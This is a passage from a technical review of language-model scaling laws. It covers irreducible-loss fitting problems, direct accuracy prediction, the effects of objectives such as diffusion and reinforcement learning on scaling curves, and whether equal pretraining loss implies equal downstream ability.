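The same improvement is a larger fraction of a smaller total, so the laboratory might wrongly conclude that models trained on code benefit from scale about one and a half times as strongly. The mistake would be hard to notice on a graph, because a straight line through the end points of either curve stays within about 4% of that curve.

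Exponents fitted to real models change in the same way. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for six Pythia models, leaving out the irreducible term changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Pearce and Song confirmed that the missing term helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues found a small compute exponent. Leaving out the term and the embeddings, and using only small models, together lowered simulated exponents from 0.155 and 0.178 to 0.066 and 0.069.

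#### Why adding the term is not a complete cure

Adding an irreducible term to the formula removes the error in the example, where the points follow the formula exactly. With real data, the term can be hard to estimate, because even the largest models' losses may be far above it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of the irreducible loss and the predictions for much larger models varied widely.

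This uncertainty can change the result of a comparison. The same researchers asked whether a transformer should rescale its internal numbers before or after each layer's main operations. When they let the two designs have different irreducible losses, rescaling afterwards seemed to do better at sizes larger than those they had tested. When they assumed a shared irreducible loss, rescaling beforehand remained better. They favoured rescaling beforehand, partly because it did better at the sizes they had trained.

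In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Some of this difference arose because the usual fitting procedure often stops short of the best fit. But on an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

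### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the claim that downstream scores are unpredictable. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on as many as 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments. Instead of predicting the loss first and the score second, they fitted accuracy Q directly to compute, at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter:

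−ln Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. For example, as −ln Q halves repeatedly, an accuracy of 25% rises to 50%, then 71%, then 84%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the two constants separately for each of twelve benchmarks and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. In a separate comparison, methods that first predicted the loss on the answers and then used it to predict accuracy had about three times the error, which they attribute to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second.

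These predictions are for individual tasks, so they answer the objection that only averages are predictable. But the twelve benchmarks are popular tests on which models of this size make clear progress, and at least four of them were also among the 17 that Gadre and colleagues had selected. When fitting the formula, Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. They acknowledge that predictions become reliable only above a compute threshold that differs by task, and that mixed tests like those in BIG-Bench may show steps or reversals. Their results are compatible with the 39% that Lourie, Hu and Cho found, because the two studies covered different sets of tasks.

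Predicting from below the threshold is much harder. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) studied a series of models whose largest member scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A standard accuracy law fitted to models with up to a tenth of its compute predicted a score 12 points too low, since most of those models had scored close to zero. They then gave the models varying amounts of help from a stronger model that could see the solutions. With help, even weak models got some answers right, and accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. A law that included both help and compute predicted the largest model's unaided score to within 3 points, even though it was fitted only to models with at most a thousandth of that model's compute.

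Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points. The researchers chose cases in which some models scored zero and others did not, so 21 points is not the typical error of a standard law. Still, the improvement suggests that part of the unpredictability comes from tests that cannot detect weak models' progress.

Good prediction also does not require an interpretable formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that no simple family of formulas covers all the curves that tasks produce. They trained a neural network to extrapolate the curves. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for fitted S-curves, but it has no exponent that could be evidence for a cause.

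The objection to the exponents in the web text and code example also applies to those of Krajewski and colleagues. In their main formula, accuracy approaches 100% with unlimited compute, but some benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions. Two tests with different ceilings could therefore appear to have different exponents. Krajewski and colleagues also offer a version with an adjustable ceiling, but that ceiling is again hard to estimate because no model has reached it.

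They also kept the training data fixed within each series. The main series was trained on 75% general web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. To check whether the result depended on this mixture, they trained a second series on C4 alone. The formula fitted well on eight tasks, but with new constants for each, so this supports the general form of the curve but not a fixed slope. On code and mathematics, the C4 models stayed at chance, while models in the main series improved with compute. That difference is better evidence for an effect of the training data than any comparison of exponents, because it is visible in the scores.

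## What changes when the objective changes and size does not

The most direct way to test whether the objective shapes a scaling curve is to train models of the same sizes on the same text with different loss functions. Changing the objective could change the curve's exponent, its coefficient and its irreducible loss.

Researchers often express a difference in coefficient as a compute multiplier. Suppose the reducible loss is k/C^a with one loss function and k′/C^a with a worse one. To reach the same loss, the worse one needs more compute by a factor of:

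(k′/k)^(1/a)

This factor is the same at every loss, and it is large because the exponent a is small. Kaplan and colleagues found a = 0.05 for total loss. At that value, making up for a 14% higher loss takes about 14 times as much compute. If the exponents differ, the factor changes with scale.

### Early comparisons

In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) trained encoders with between about 10,000 and 85 million parameters. These models process a whole passage at once and predict its hidden tokens. The researchers kept the architecture and the Wikipedia text the same and changed which tokens they hid. One objective hid tokens at random, and the other hid whole phrases whose words tend to occur together, so that a model could not predict "York" just from "New". With both objectives, the loss followed a power law with an R² above 0.99. The researchers pointed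 out a difference in slope between two ratios of width to depth, which appeared with both objectives.

The two losses are hard to compare because hidden phrases are harder to guess than single tokens. Ivgi and colleagues therefore trained the models further on nine language tasks and used the smaller ones to predict which objective would score higher at 85 million parameters. They were right on seven tasks, including all four on which the small models closely followed a power law. On SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, they predicted that hiding phrases would score 1.3 points higher, and it scored 1.1 higher. On CoLA, which tests whether models can recognize grammatical sentences, they predicted that hiding phrases would score 2.1 points higher, but it scored 4.3 lower.

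Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, changed the objective of much larger models, but only at the end of training. They trained Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, a little longer on a mixture of tasks, a method they call UL2R. The largest model had to continue a given opening in half of the examples and restore missing stretches of text in the rest. These stretches were short in some examples and long or numerous in others. The additional training used text from PaLM's original training mixture and took only 0.16% more compute for the 540-billion-parameter model.

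With UL2R, the largest model matched the finished PaLM using 2.35 times less compute. The improved curve shows average scores on 26 downstream tasks, because losses under the two objectives are not comparable. At 540 billion parameters it has only three points, too few to distinguish a change in the coefficient from a change in the exponent. The advantage at that size was still growing at the end of training, whereas at 8 billion parameters it shrank as PaLM's scores levelled off. UL2R also let the models read the opening of each text in both directions, and it usually ended with a very low learning rate, which can improve a model by itself.

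The experiment shows that the size at which a score jumps can depend on the objective. On some BIG-Bench tasks, the original PaLM did no better than chance until it had 540 billion parameters. After UL2R training, models with 62 billion or even 8 billion parameters did better than chance on some of these tasks.

### Prefix and causal language modelling

Causal language modelling is the usual next-token prediction. In prefix language modelling, a model reads the opening of a text and predicts only the rest. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared the two in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, with 1.6 trillion tokens of the same text. They tested every model on predicting the last 1,024 tokens of 2,048-token passages, so the perplexities are comparable.

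The exponents were similar for both objectives, on text like the training data and on text from other sources. The coefficients differed when the researchers plotted perplexity against the number of parameters, with the prefix models consistently higher. When they plotted it against training compute, the two curves almost coincided.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the objective, because the architecture and the number of predicted tokens changed with it. The causal models had a single stack of layers that processed every token. The prefix models had an encoder for the opening and a separate decoder for the rest, so each token went through only about half the layers. A causal model therefore took roughly twice as much compute to train as a prefix model with the same number of parameters. The prefix models also predicted only half the tokens, or 0.8 trillion, so they had less to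 learn from.

Zhang and colleagues also compared intermediate checkpoints to find the lowest perplexity for each amount of compute. The prefix models did slightly better at small budgets, but the causal models did better at larger ones. This suggests that causal modelling benefits somewhat more from additional compute, even though the fitted exponents are similar.

Before instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of tasks with their answers, the prefix models did much worse than the causal models on downstream tasks. The 8-billion-parameter prefix model scored much lower than the 4-billion-parameter causal one, although their perplexities were similar. After instruction tuning, the prefix models caught up and sometimes did better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the causal models had done better at first mainly because their objective was closer to the format of the tests.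 The causal models also improved greatly when the researchers let them read the input in both directions during instruction tuning, so the prefix models' recovery is probably partly due to their architecture.

### Next-token prediction and diffusion

Diffusion language models, which learn to restore damaged text, write by starting from pure noise and restoring it in steps, often filling in many tokens at once. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared next-token prediction with three diffusion methods:

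- Masked diffusion replaces tokens with blanks, and the model fills them in.
- Duo replaces tokens with random ones, so the model can correct any token several times.
- Eso-LM also fills in blanks, but processes the tokens in a random order and looks only at earlier ones in that order. This lets it reuse earlier calculations when it writes.

All the models used the same basic transformer design, training text and tokeniser. They ranged from 14 million to 1.7 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. At each of five compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, the researchers estimated the best model size and its loss. They then fitted a power law across the budgets for each method.

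| Method | Tokens the model can use | Compute needed to match next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Earlier ones | 1 |
| Masked diffusion, original loss | All | 16 times |
| Masked diffusion, simplified loss | All | 14 times |
| Duo | All | 23 times |
| Eso-LM | Earlier ones in a random order | 32 times |

The fitted exponents were comparable across methods, so the methods differed mainly in the coefficient. This is consistent with the view that general mechanisms determine the exponent, but also with the view that the data determine it, because all the methods used the same text.

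The largest compute budget is only 17 times the smallest, which is too narrow a range to rule out small differences in exponent. If one method had an exponent of 0.050 and another 0.045, the compute multiplier between them would grow by only about 37% over that range but would more than double with every further thousandfold increase in compute. The multipliers for Duo and Eso-LM also depend on extrapolation. If Duo needs 23 times as much compute, its best loss at 10²⁰ operations equals the loss of a next-token model trained with about 4 × 10¹⁸, which is below the smallest budget tested. The researchers also fitted the total loss without an irreducible term, so the results do not show whether that term changed.

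For the same compute, the best diffusion models also had about half as many parameters as the best next-token models, so they learned from more text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best size depends on A/B, the ratio of the model-size coefficient to the data coefficient. With the corrected exponents, a best size half as large implies a ratio about 1.6 times smaller. A rule such as 20 tokens per parameter therefore depends on the objective.

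#### Separating the loss function from the attention pattern

The two versions of masked diffusion provide the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in the training loss. The original loss weights each prediction of a blank token by 1/t, where t is the average share of tokens that are blank. Each prediction therefore has a weight of 100 if 1% of the tokens are blank, but only 2 if half are. These uneven weights make training noisy. The simplified loss gives every prediction a weight of 1.

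Sahoo and colleagues scored both versions of masked diffusion with the original formula. The original version needed 16 times as much compute as next-token prediction, as Nie and colleagues had also found in an earlier study. The simplified loss reduced this to 14 times, a saving of about 12%. This result conflicts with the introduction to Sahoo and colleagues' paper, which describes the simplified loss as bringing masked diffusion to within about 12% of next-token prediction.

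Changing the attention pattern had a larger effect. Eso-LM had the same simplified loss and scoring formula as masked diffusion in these experiments, but it needed 32 times as much compute as next-token prediction, while masked diffusion needed 14 times as much. The increase was mainly because each Eso-LM prediction could use less of the surrounding text. Next-token prediction and masked diffusion differ in both loss function and attention pattern, so the factor of 14 is not an effect of the loss function alone.

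#### Why the perplexities are hard to compare

A next-token model gives an exact probability for a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model can arrive at the same text by many routes, depending on the order in which it restores or corrects the tokens. The probability of the text is the sum over all these routes, and there are too many to compute. Researchers therefore average over a sample of routes, which gives an upper bound on the loss:

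reported loss = true loss + gap

The gap between reported and true loss measures the mismatch between how training turns a text into noise and how the model would have generated that text from noise. It is never negative, but its size depends on the type of noise. Suppose one method has a reported loss of 3.2 and a gap of 0.1, while another has a reported loss of 3.3 and a gap of 0.3. The first method has the lower reported loss but the higher true loss, 3.1 compared with 3.0.

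Sahoo and colleagues therefore consider perplexity meaningful for comparing diffusion methods within one family but potentially misleading for comparing families. Duo's higher multiplier, 23 against 14 for masked diffusion, does not prove that random replacement is the worse objective. Both multipliers may also overstate how far the diffusion methods are behind next-token prediction, because the loss of next-token prediction is exact.

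At a larger scale, the researchers trained one model with 1.7 billion parameters by each method on 2.1 trillion tokens. They then trained each model further on 385,000 mathematical problems, many of them generated by GPT-4, and tested it on GSM8K.

| Method | ARC-Easy, before further training | GSM8K, after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 72.7 | 62.9 |
| Masked diffusion | 50.5 | 58.8 |
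| Duo | 53.4 | 65.8 |
| Eso-LM | 46.0 | 33.4 |

Before the further training, next-token prediction was best on all six tests of general knowledge and reading. Afterward, Duo was best at mathematics despite its worse perplexity. All the models wrote their GSM8K answers one token at a time from left to right, so Duo's advantage did not come from generating answers differently.

The ranking on GSM8K is less certain than the table suggests. Duo answered only about 38 more of the 1,319 questions correctly than next-token prediction did, and each method had only one pretrained model. Four of the six settings tried for Duo's further training beat next-token prediction's best result, which makes luck alone a less likely explanation. But the next-token model did best at the lowest peak learning rate tried, so an even lower one might have improved its score. Masked diffusion also reached 61.7 with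 another setting, which would put it close to next-token prediction.

### The sigmoid in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes both the loss function and the text the model learns from. The model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the more successful answers more likely. The usual scaling curve follows a single model as it receives more of this training, so the number of parameters stays the same.

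Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted these curves with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. They spent more than 400,000 hours of processor (GPU) time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematical problems. Their score, R, is the average share of correct answers on problems held out from training:

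R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, and the other three constants come from the fit. A is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

Suppose a model's score starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with B = 2 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. The table compares its sigmoid curve with a log-linear fit, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score.

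| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 8,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 16,000 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

#### Where the bend comes from

Any score that cannot exceed 1 has to level off, whatever the training objective. Krajewski and colleagues found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in pretraining too. The shape alone is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning has a special effect.

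At high compute, the sigmoid even turns into the kind of curve familiar from pretraining. When C is much larger than C_mid, the share of wrong answers is approximately:

1 − R ≈ (1 − A) + D/C^B, where D = (A − R₀)·C_mid^B

This is a power law plus a constant, with 1 − A in the role of the irreducible loss.

The lower half of the S could come from the objective. In a simple case, a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and a softmax gives the right one probability p. If training directly maximises the expected reward, as in reinforcement learning, p rises at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². If training minimises cross-entropy on the right answer, the rate is proportional to p(1 − p)². The first rate is p times the second. At p = 0.01, reinforcement learning is 100 times slower, because the model rarely produces a right answer to learn from. Near p = 1, the two rates are almost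 the same, so in this case the flattening at the top is not specific to reinforcement learning.

The experiments provide little evidence about that slow start. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves only to data from after about 1,500 GPU-hours, which left out an early stage in which the score rose quickly. Reinforcement learning also usually starts from a model that can already solve some of the problems.

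A cap at 1 also cannot explain where the curves level off. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and its fitted ceiling was 0.645. A power law fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which changed to 0.74 when more of the early points were left out. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times and closely predicted the second half.

To test whether the loss function sets this lower ceiling, Khatri and colleagues compared three loss functions that use the same reward but limit each update differently. DAPO ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction, while CISPO keeps learning from the token but caps its weight. In the initial set-up, CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO. In the final set-up, which combined several other improvements, the ceilings were similar and the curves differed mainly in steepness, with B = 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77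 for DAPO.

Changes unrelated to the objective also raised the ceiling. In the initial set-up, more precise arithmetic in the model's output layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs had ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so this difference is much larger than the noise. The ceiling was also higher with larger batches, a higher limit on answer length, and a larger model. A ceiling below 1 therefore depends on the whole set-up, including model size, and not just on the loss function.

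#### Sigmoid and log-linear fits

In the example, a sigmoid and a log-linear curve match exactly up to 4,000 GPU-hours and then separate. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found the same difficulty in real training. They used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 math problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both kinds of curve to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

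Within the fitted range, the log-linear and sigmoid curves were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond it, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the model also trained on coding problems levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Both models had the same size and loss function, so the added coding problems may have changed the shape of the curve. But each mixture was run only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

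Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the agreement. In their simplified account, a model first selects a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning mainly makes valid strategies more likely. They prove that a sigmoid and a log-linear curve both approximate the resulting improvement over a limited range of compute. A good fit with either curve is therefore weak evidence about what happens with more compute.

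The fitted ceiling also depends on the test. The table gives the sigmoid's ceiling for each model on five tests.

| Test | Mathematics only | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 0.69 | 0.76 |

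Each column describes a single training run, so neither the objective nor the model size can explain the differences within it. The ceilings of 1.00 are the highest value the fit allowed. On LiveCodeBench, the mathematics-only model's estimated midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours away, so the data contained no sign of a ceiling. The exponents are also unstable. B for the mathematics-only model on AIME 2025 rose from 1.71 to 3.05 when the researchers measured compute in training steps instead of GPU-hours.

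### How pretraining changes the effect of reinforcement learning

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the reinforcement-learning method the same and varied the pretraining. They used chess because a program can check every move and because the models could be small enough to train from start to finish many times. The models first learned to predict the next token in records of human games, then practised writing out possible continuations before choosing a move. In reinforcement learning, they attempted chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

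The researchers applied reinforcement learning to 36 pretrained checkpoints with 20 to 680 million parameters. Few of the runs were long enough to reveal a ceiling, so they fitted log-linear curves, which have a height and a slope but no ceiling. The score after a given amount of reinforcement learning closely followed the pretraining loss. The rank correlation between the two ranged in size from 0.93 after little reinforcement learning to 0.99 after the most, where 1 would mean that the loss predicts the exact order of the scores.

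The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve depended more on the amount of pretraining text than on model size. Models that had learned from more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. The correlation between the slope and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84. With the amount of text held fixed in the statistical fit, larger models also improved slightly faster. The slope is therefore partly an effect of the pretraining objective and of how long the model trained on it.

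Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they used reinforcement learning to train 14 checkpoints of a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical problems. The checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, after between 10 and 200 billion tokens, so loss and amount of text changed together and the experiment cannot separate their effects. In both domains, the pretraining text was closely related to the later tasks, so pretraining loss on general text might be a less accurate guide.

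#### One attempt or sixteen

The effect of reinforcement learning depended on how many attempts the researchers allowed. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of sixteen is. If each attempt at a puzzle succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@16 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. Training can raise one score and lower the other, as an invented example with two puzzles shows.

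| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, easier puzzle | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Chance per attempt, harder puzzle | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Average pass@16 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Sixteen attempts were already enough to solve the easier puzzle, so the improvement there hardly changes pass@16, but the decline on the harder puzzle lowers it a lot.

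In the chess experiments, pass@1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning. Pass@16 improved for the smallest model but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. For those larger models, using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more. The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore depends on the metric. For pass@1, the best share for reinforcement learning grew with total compute, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters.

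The models' move probabilities suggest why. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes made a very improbable correct move likely, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves. Training rewards single attempts, so it does not directly reward keeping a variety of answers, which would help over sixteen attempts.

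Results for larger models are also mixed. When Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen model with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 16% to 33%, while its pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%, a drop of only two of the 30 questions. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 4% to 10% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

The training data can also affect the two scores differently. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the original model had a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@1024 of 63%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised these to 26% and 64%. Adding coding problems to the training raised pass@1 to 32% but lowered pass@1024 to 60%.

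## Whether equal training loss means equal ability

The constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues give a pretraining loss of 2.39 nats for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters reaches the same loss after about 98 billion tokens. If the two models also have the same abilities, the tenfold difference in size matters only because it changes how much text a model needs to reach that loss.

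A larger model, more text and longer training can all lower the same training loss. If models with equal loss always had equal abilities, size would affect ability only by lowering the loss. Once we knew a model's loss, its size would give us no further information about its abilities. The effect of size could still be large, since larger models reach lower losses, but a curve of ability against size would just combine a curve of loss against size with a curve of ability against loss.

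Researchers can test whether equal training loss means equal ability by comparing models that reached the same loss in different ways. Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss for three model sizes, and the scores fell on roughly the same curves, which is consistent with the premise.

### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six collections of text, including web pages, mathematics and code. The architecture, tokeniser and optimiser settings followed one recipe throughout. They found that one loss predicts another through a shifted power law:

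L₁ ≈ K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the known loss and L₁ the one to predict. E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible parts of the two losses, which the researchers estimated from separate scaling laws. Only K and κ come from fitting one loss to the other. The same formula worked for three comparisons:

- **Training loss to training loss:** two models of the same size learn from equal amounts of different text, and each has its loss measured on its own kind of text.
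- **Training loss to test loss:** a single model has its loss measured on its own kind of text and on something else.
- **Test loss to test loss:** two models of the same size learn from equal amounts of different text and take the same test.

To check the formula, the researchers trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each collection, using about 20 times the largest compute budget used to fit the curves. The curves generally extended well to these models, although results on most question-answering tests were noisy.

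Comparing training losses also helps show whether data change the exponent of a scaling law. The comparison is close to the experiment Liu and Gore called for, in which only the data change. If the reducible part of L₀ falls as C^(−a), the reducible part of L₁ falls as C^(−κa), so κ is the ratio of the two exponents. Across all pairs of collections, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, while K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72, so most of the difference was in the coefficient. But assuming κ = 1 made the extrapolations substantially worse, so the exponents were not quite equal.

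#### A worked example

For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated an irreducible loss of 1.97. They also measured the loss on the correct answers to two tests. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. The fitted formulas are:

HellaSwag: L₁ = 0.93(L₀ − 1.97)^1.08 + 2.12
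ARC-Easy: L₁ = 4.68(L₀ − 1.97)^0.36 + 0.07

| Training loss, L₀ | Reducible part | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on ARC-Easy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 1.00 | 3.05 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 0.50 | 2.56 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.91 |

The loss in the last row is close to what the researchers' scaling law predicts for the 3.3-billion-parameter model. On HellaSwag, the answer loss falls by 0.98 nats for each nat of reduction in training loss in the first step, and by 0.93 in the second. On ARC-Easy, the rate rises from 2.1 to 3.2 because κ is well below 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that science questions draw on rarer parts of the training text, which models learn late.

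The ARC-Easy formula is less reliable. Its floor of 0.07 implies that an ideal FineWeb-Edu model would be almost certain of every answer, and the researchers describe such floors as fundamentally hard to estimate. They also predicted the large models' test losses on each new collection from eight small runs and the FineWeb-Edu results. Their best method was off by 1.2% on HellaSwag but by 10.2% on ARC-Easy.

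Each formula covers models of many sizes, which supports the idea that size affects these test losses through the training loss. But the formula changes with the training text. Models trained on English web pages improved less and less on code as their training loss fell, and even their extrapolated minimum loss on code was well above the loss of models trained on code.

### When the training data stay the same

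Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues asked which parts of the training recipe move the curve linking one loss to another. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), some from published models and others from their own models, most of which had about 400 million parameters.

They changed one part of the recipe, trained new models from scratch and checked whether the results fell on the old curve. To compare training texts, tokenisers or architectures, they varied one and matched the other two. When comparing tokenisers, they measured loss per byte of text, because tokenisers split text differently. In their own models, they also varied depth, width, the length of text a model could read, the learning rate and its schedule, and weight decay.

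Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokeniser or architecture moved it slightly, and the other changes had little or no visible effect. The architectures included Llama, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text it has read instead of using attention. The table compares pairs of these models after about 8 billion training tokens.

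| Training text | Architecture | Loss on similar text | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on answers to five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
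| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 have the same average loss on the five text collections, but their test losses differ by 0.74 nats. Changing the architecture but not the training text shifts the test loss by 0.02 to 0.16 nats. The match between architectures is only approximate, though. On ARC-Easy, the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 5.27 and the Llama model 5.73, even though they had equal loss on text like their training data.

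Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained all their models with standard next-token prediction, so their experiment shows an effect of the data and leaves open whether another loss function would move the curve. They also hardly compared optimisers, because they left out the runs with plain Adam, which generally failed to converge. They mention two possible exceptions to their conclusion. Some published models that use the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them fell on a different curve. Another study found that gradually increasing a model's depth during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy.

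In 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues named the result the *perplexity-capability correspondence*, meaning that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. They assume this in their own experiments. The correspondence is compatible with the finding that only 39% of tasks scaled predictably, because a score can depend on loss alone and still follow an irregular curve.

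Under the skill model of Michaud and colleagues, two models with equal loss on the same text have learned the same skills, but different text would have taught them skills in a different order. This is one possible explanation for why equal loss means equal ability only when the training text is the same.

*LLMs on the Line* measured test performance by the loss on correct answers, which does not determine accuracy on multiple-choice tests. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern for accuracy. Across models of different sizes, trained with different strategies for expanding a limited supply of text, average accuracy on five tests followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss. However, an average can hide differences on individual tests.

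*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) measures how well validation loss predicts test performance in models of 60 to 350 million parameters, comparing ordinary training with methods that save memory by restricting the model's parameters or their updates to simpler forms. Validation loss accounted for 84% of the variation in test performance. Adding eight measurements of the models' internal geometry raised this to 91%. Extra predictors always improve a fit to the same data, but predictions for models left out of the fit also improved, with the correlation rising from about 0.87 to 0.90. The study had only one run for each method and size.

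### Same outputs, different internal representations

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models that have the same loss on the same data but differ in usefulness. They generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models to nearly that level. One dataset came from a random grammar, another from a simple process with hidden states, and a third from an existing language model with a reduced vocabulary. The models learned to fill in a missing token.

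To compare the models, the researchers often used a linear probe. They froze the model and trained a simple classifier to solve a new task from the numbers inside it. Three changes affected the results while leaving the pretraining loss almost the same:

- **More training:** accuracy on the new task kept rising after the loss had levelled off.
- **A larger model:** accuracy rose by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three datasets.
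- **A different training procedure:** one that deliberately made the model less useful for new tasks lowered accuracy on one grammar task from 89.9% to 83.1%, while the loss changed only from 3.204 to 3.206.

A lookup table containing the exact probability of every possible token had perfect pretraining loss, but a linear probe on its probabilities reached only 71.2% on the same task. The probabilities alone do not encode the underlying grammar in a form that a simple classifier can use.

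#### Why training might favour more useful solutions

Many different parameter settings can give the same minimal loss. Liu and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to find *flat* ones, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, Tr H, which sums the loss's curvature along each parameter. A smaller trace means a flatter solution.

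Even at the minimum, each training example still pushes the parameters in some direction, because the hidden token is partly unpredictable. The pushes cancel on average but keep the parameters moving. At the minimum, the pushes vary most in the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. The researchers prove that, with very small steps, stochastic gradient descent therefore drifts along the set of minimal-loss solutions towards flatter ones:

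dθ/dt = −¼ ∇Tr H(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, t is rescaled training time, and the gradient counts only directions that keep the loss minimal.

Through this mechanism, model size affects ability even when the loss stays the same. A large model can reproduce a small one by duplicating its parts, so it has at least as many flat solutions. On the grammar data, as model size increased at nearly equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

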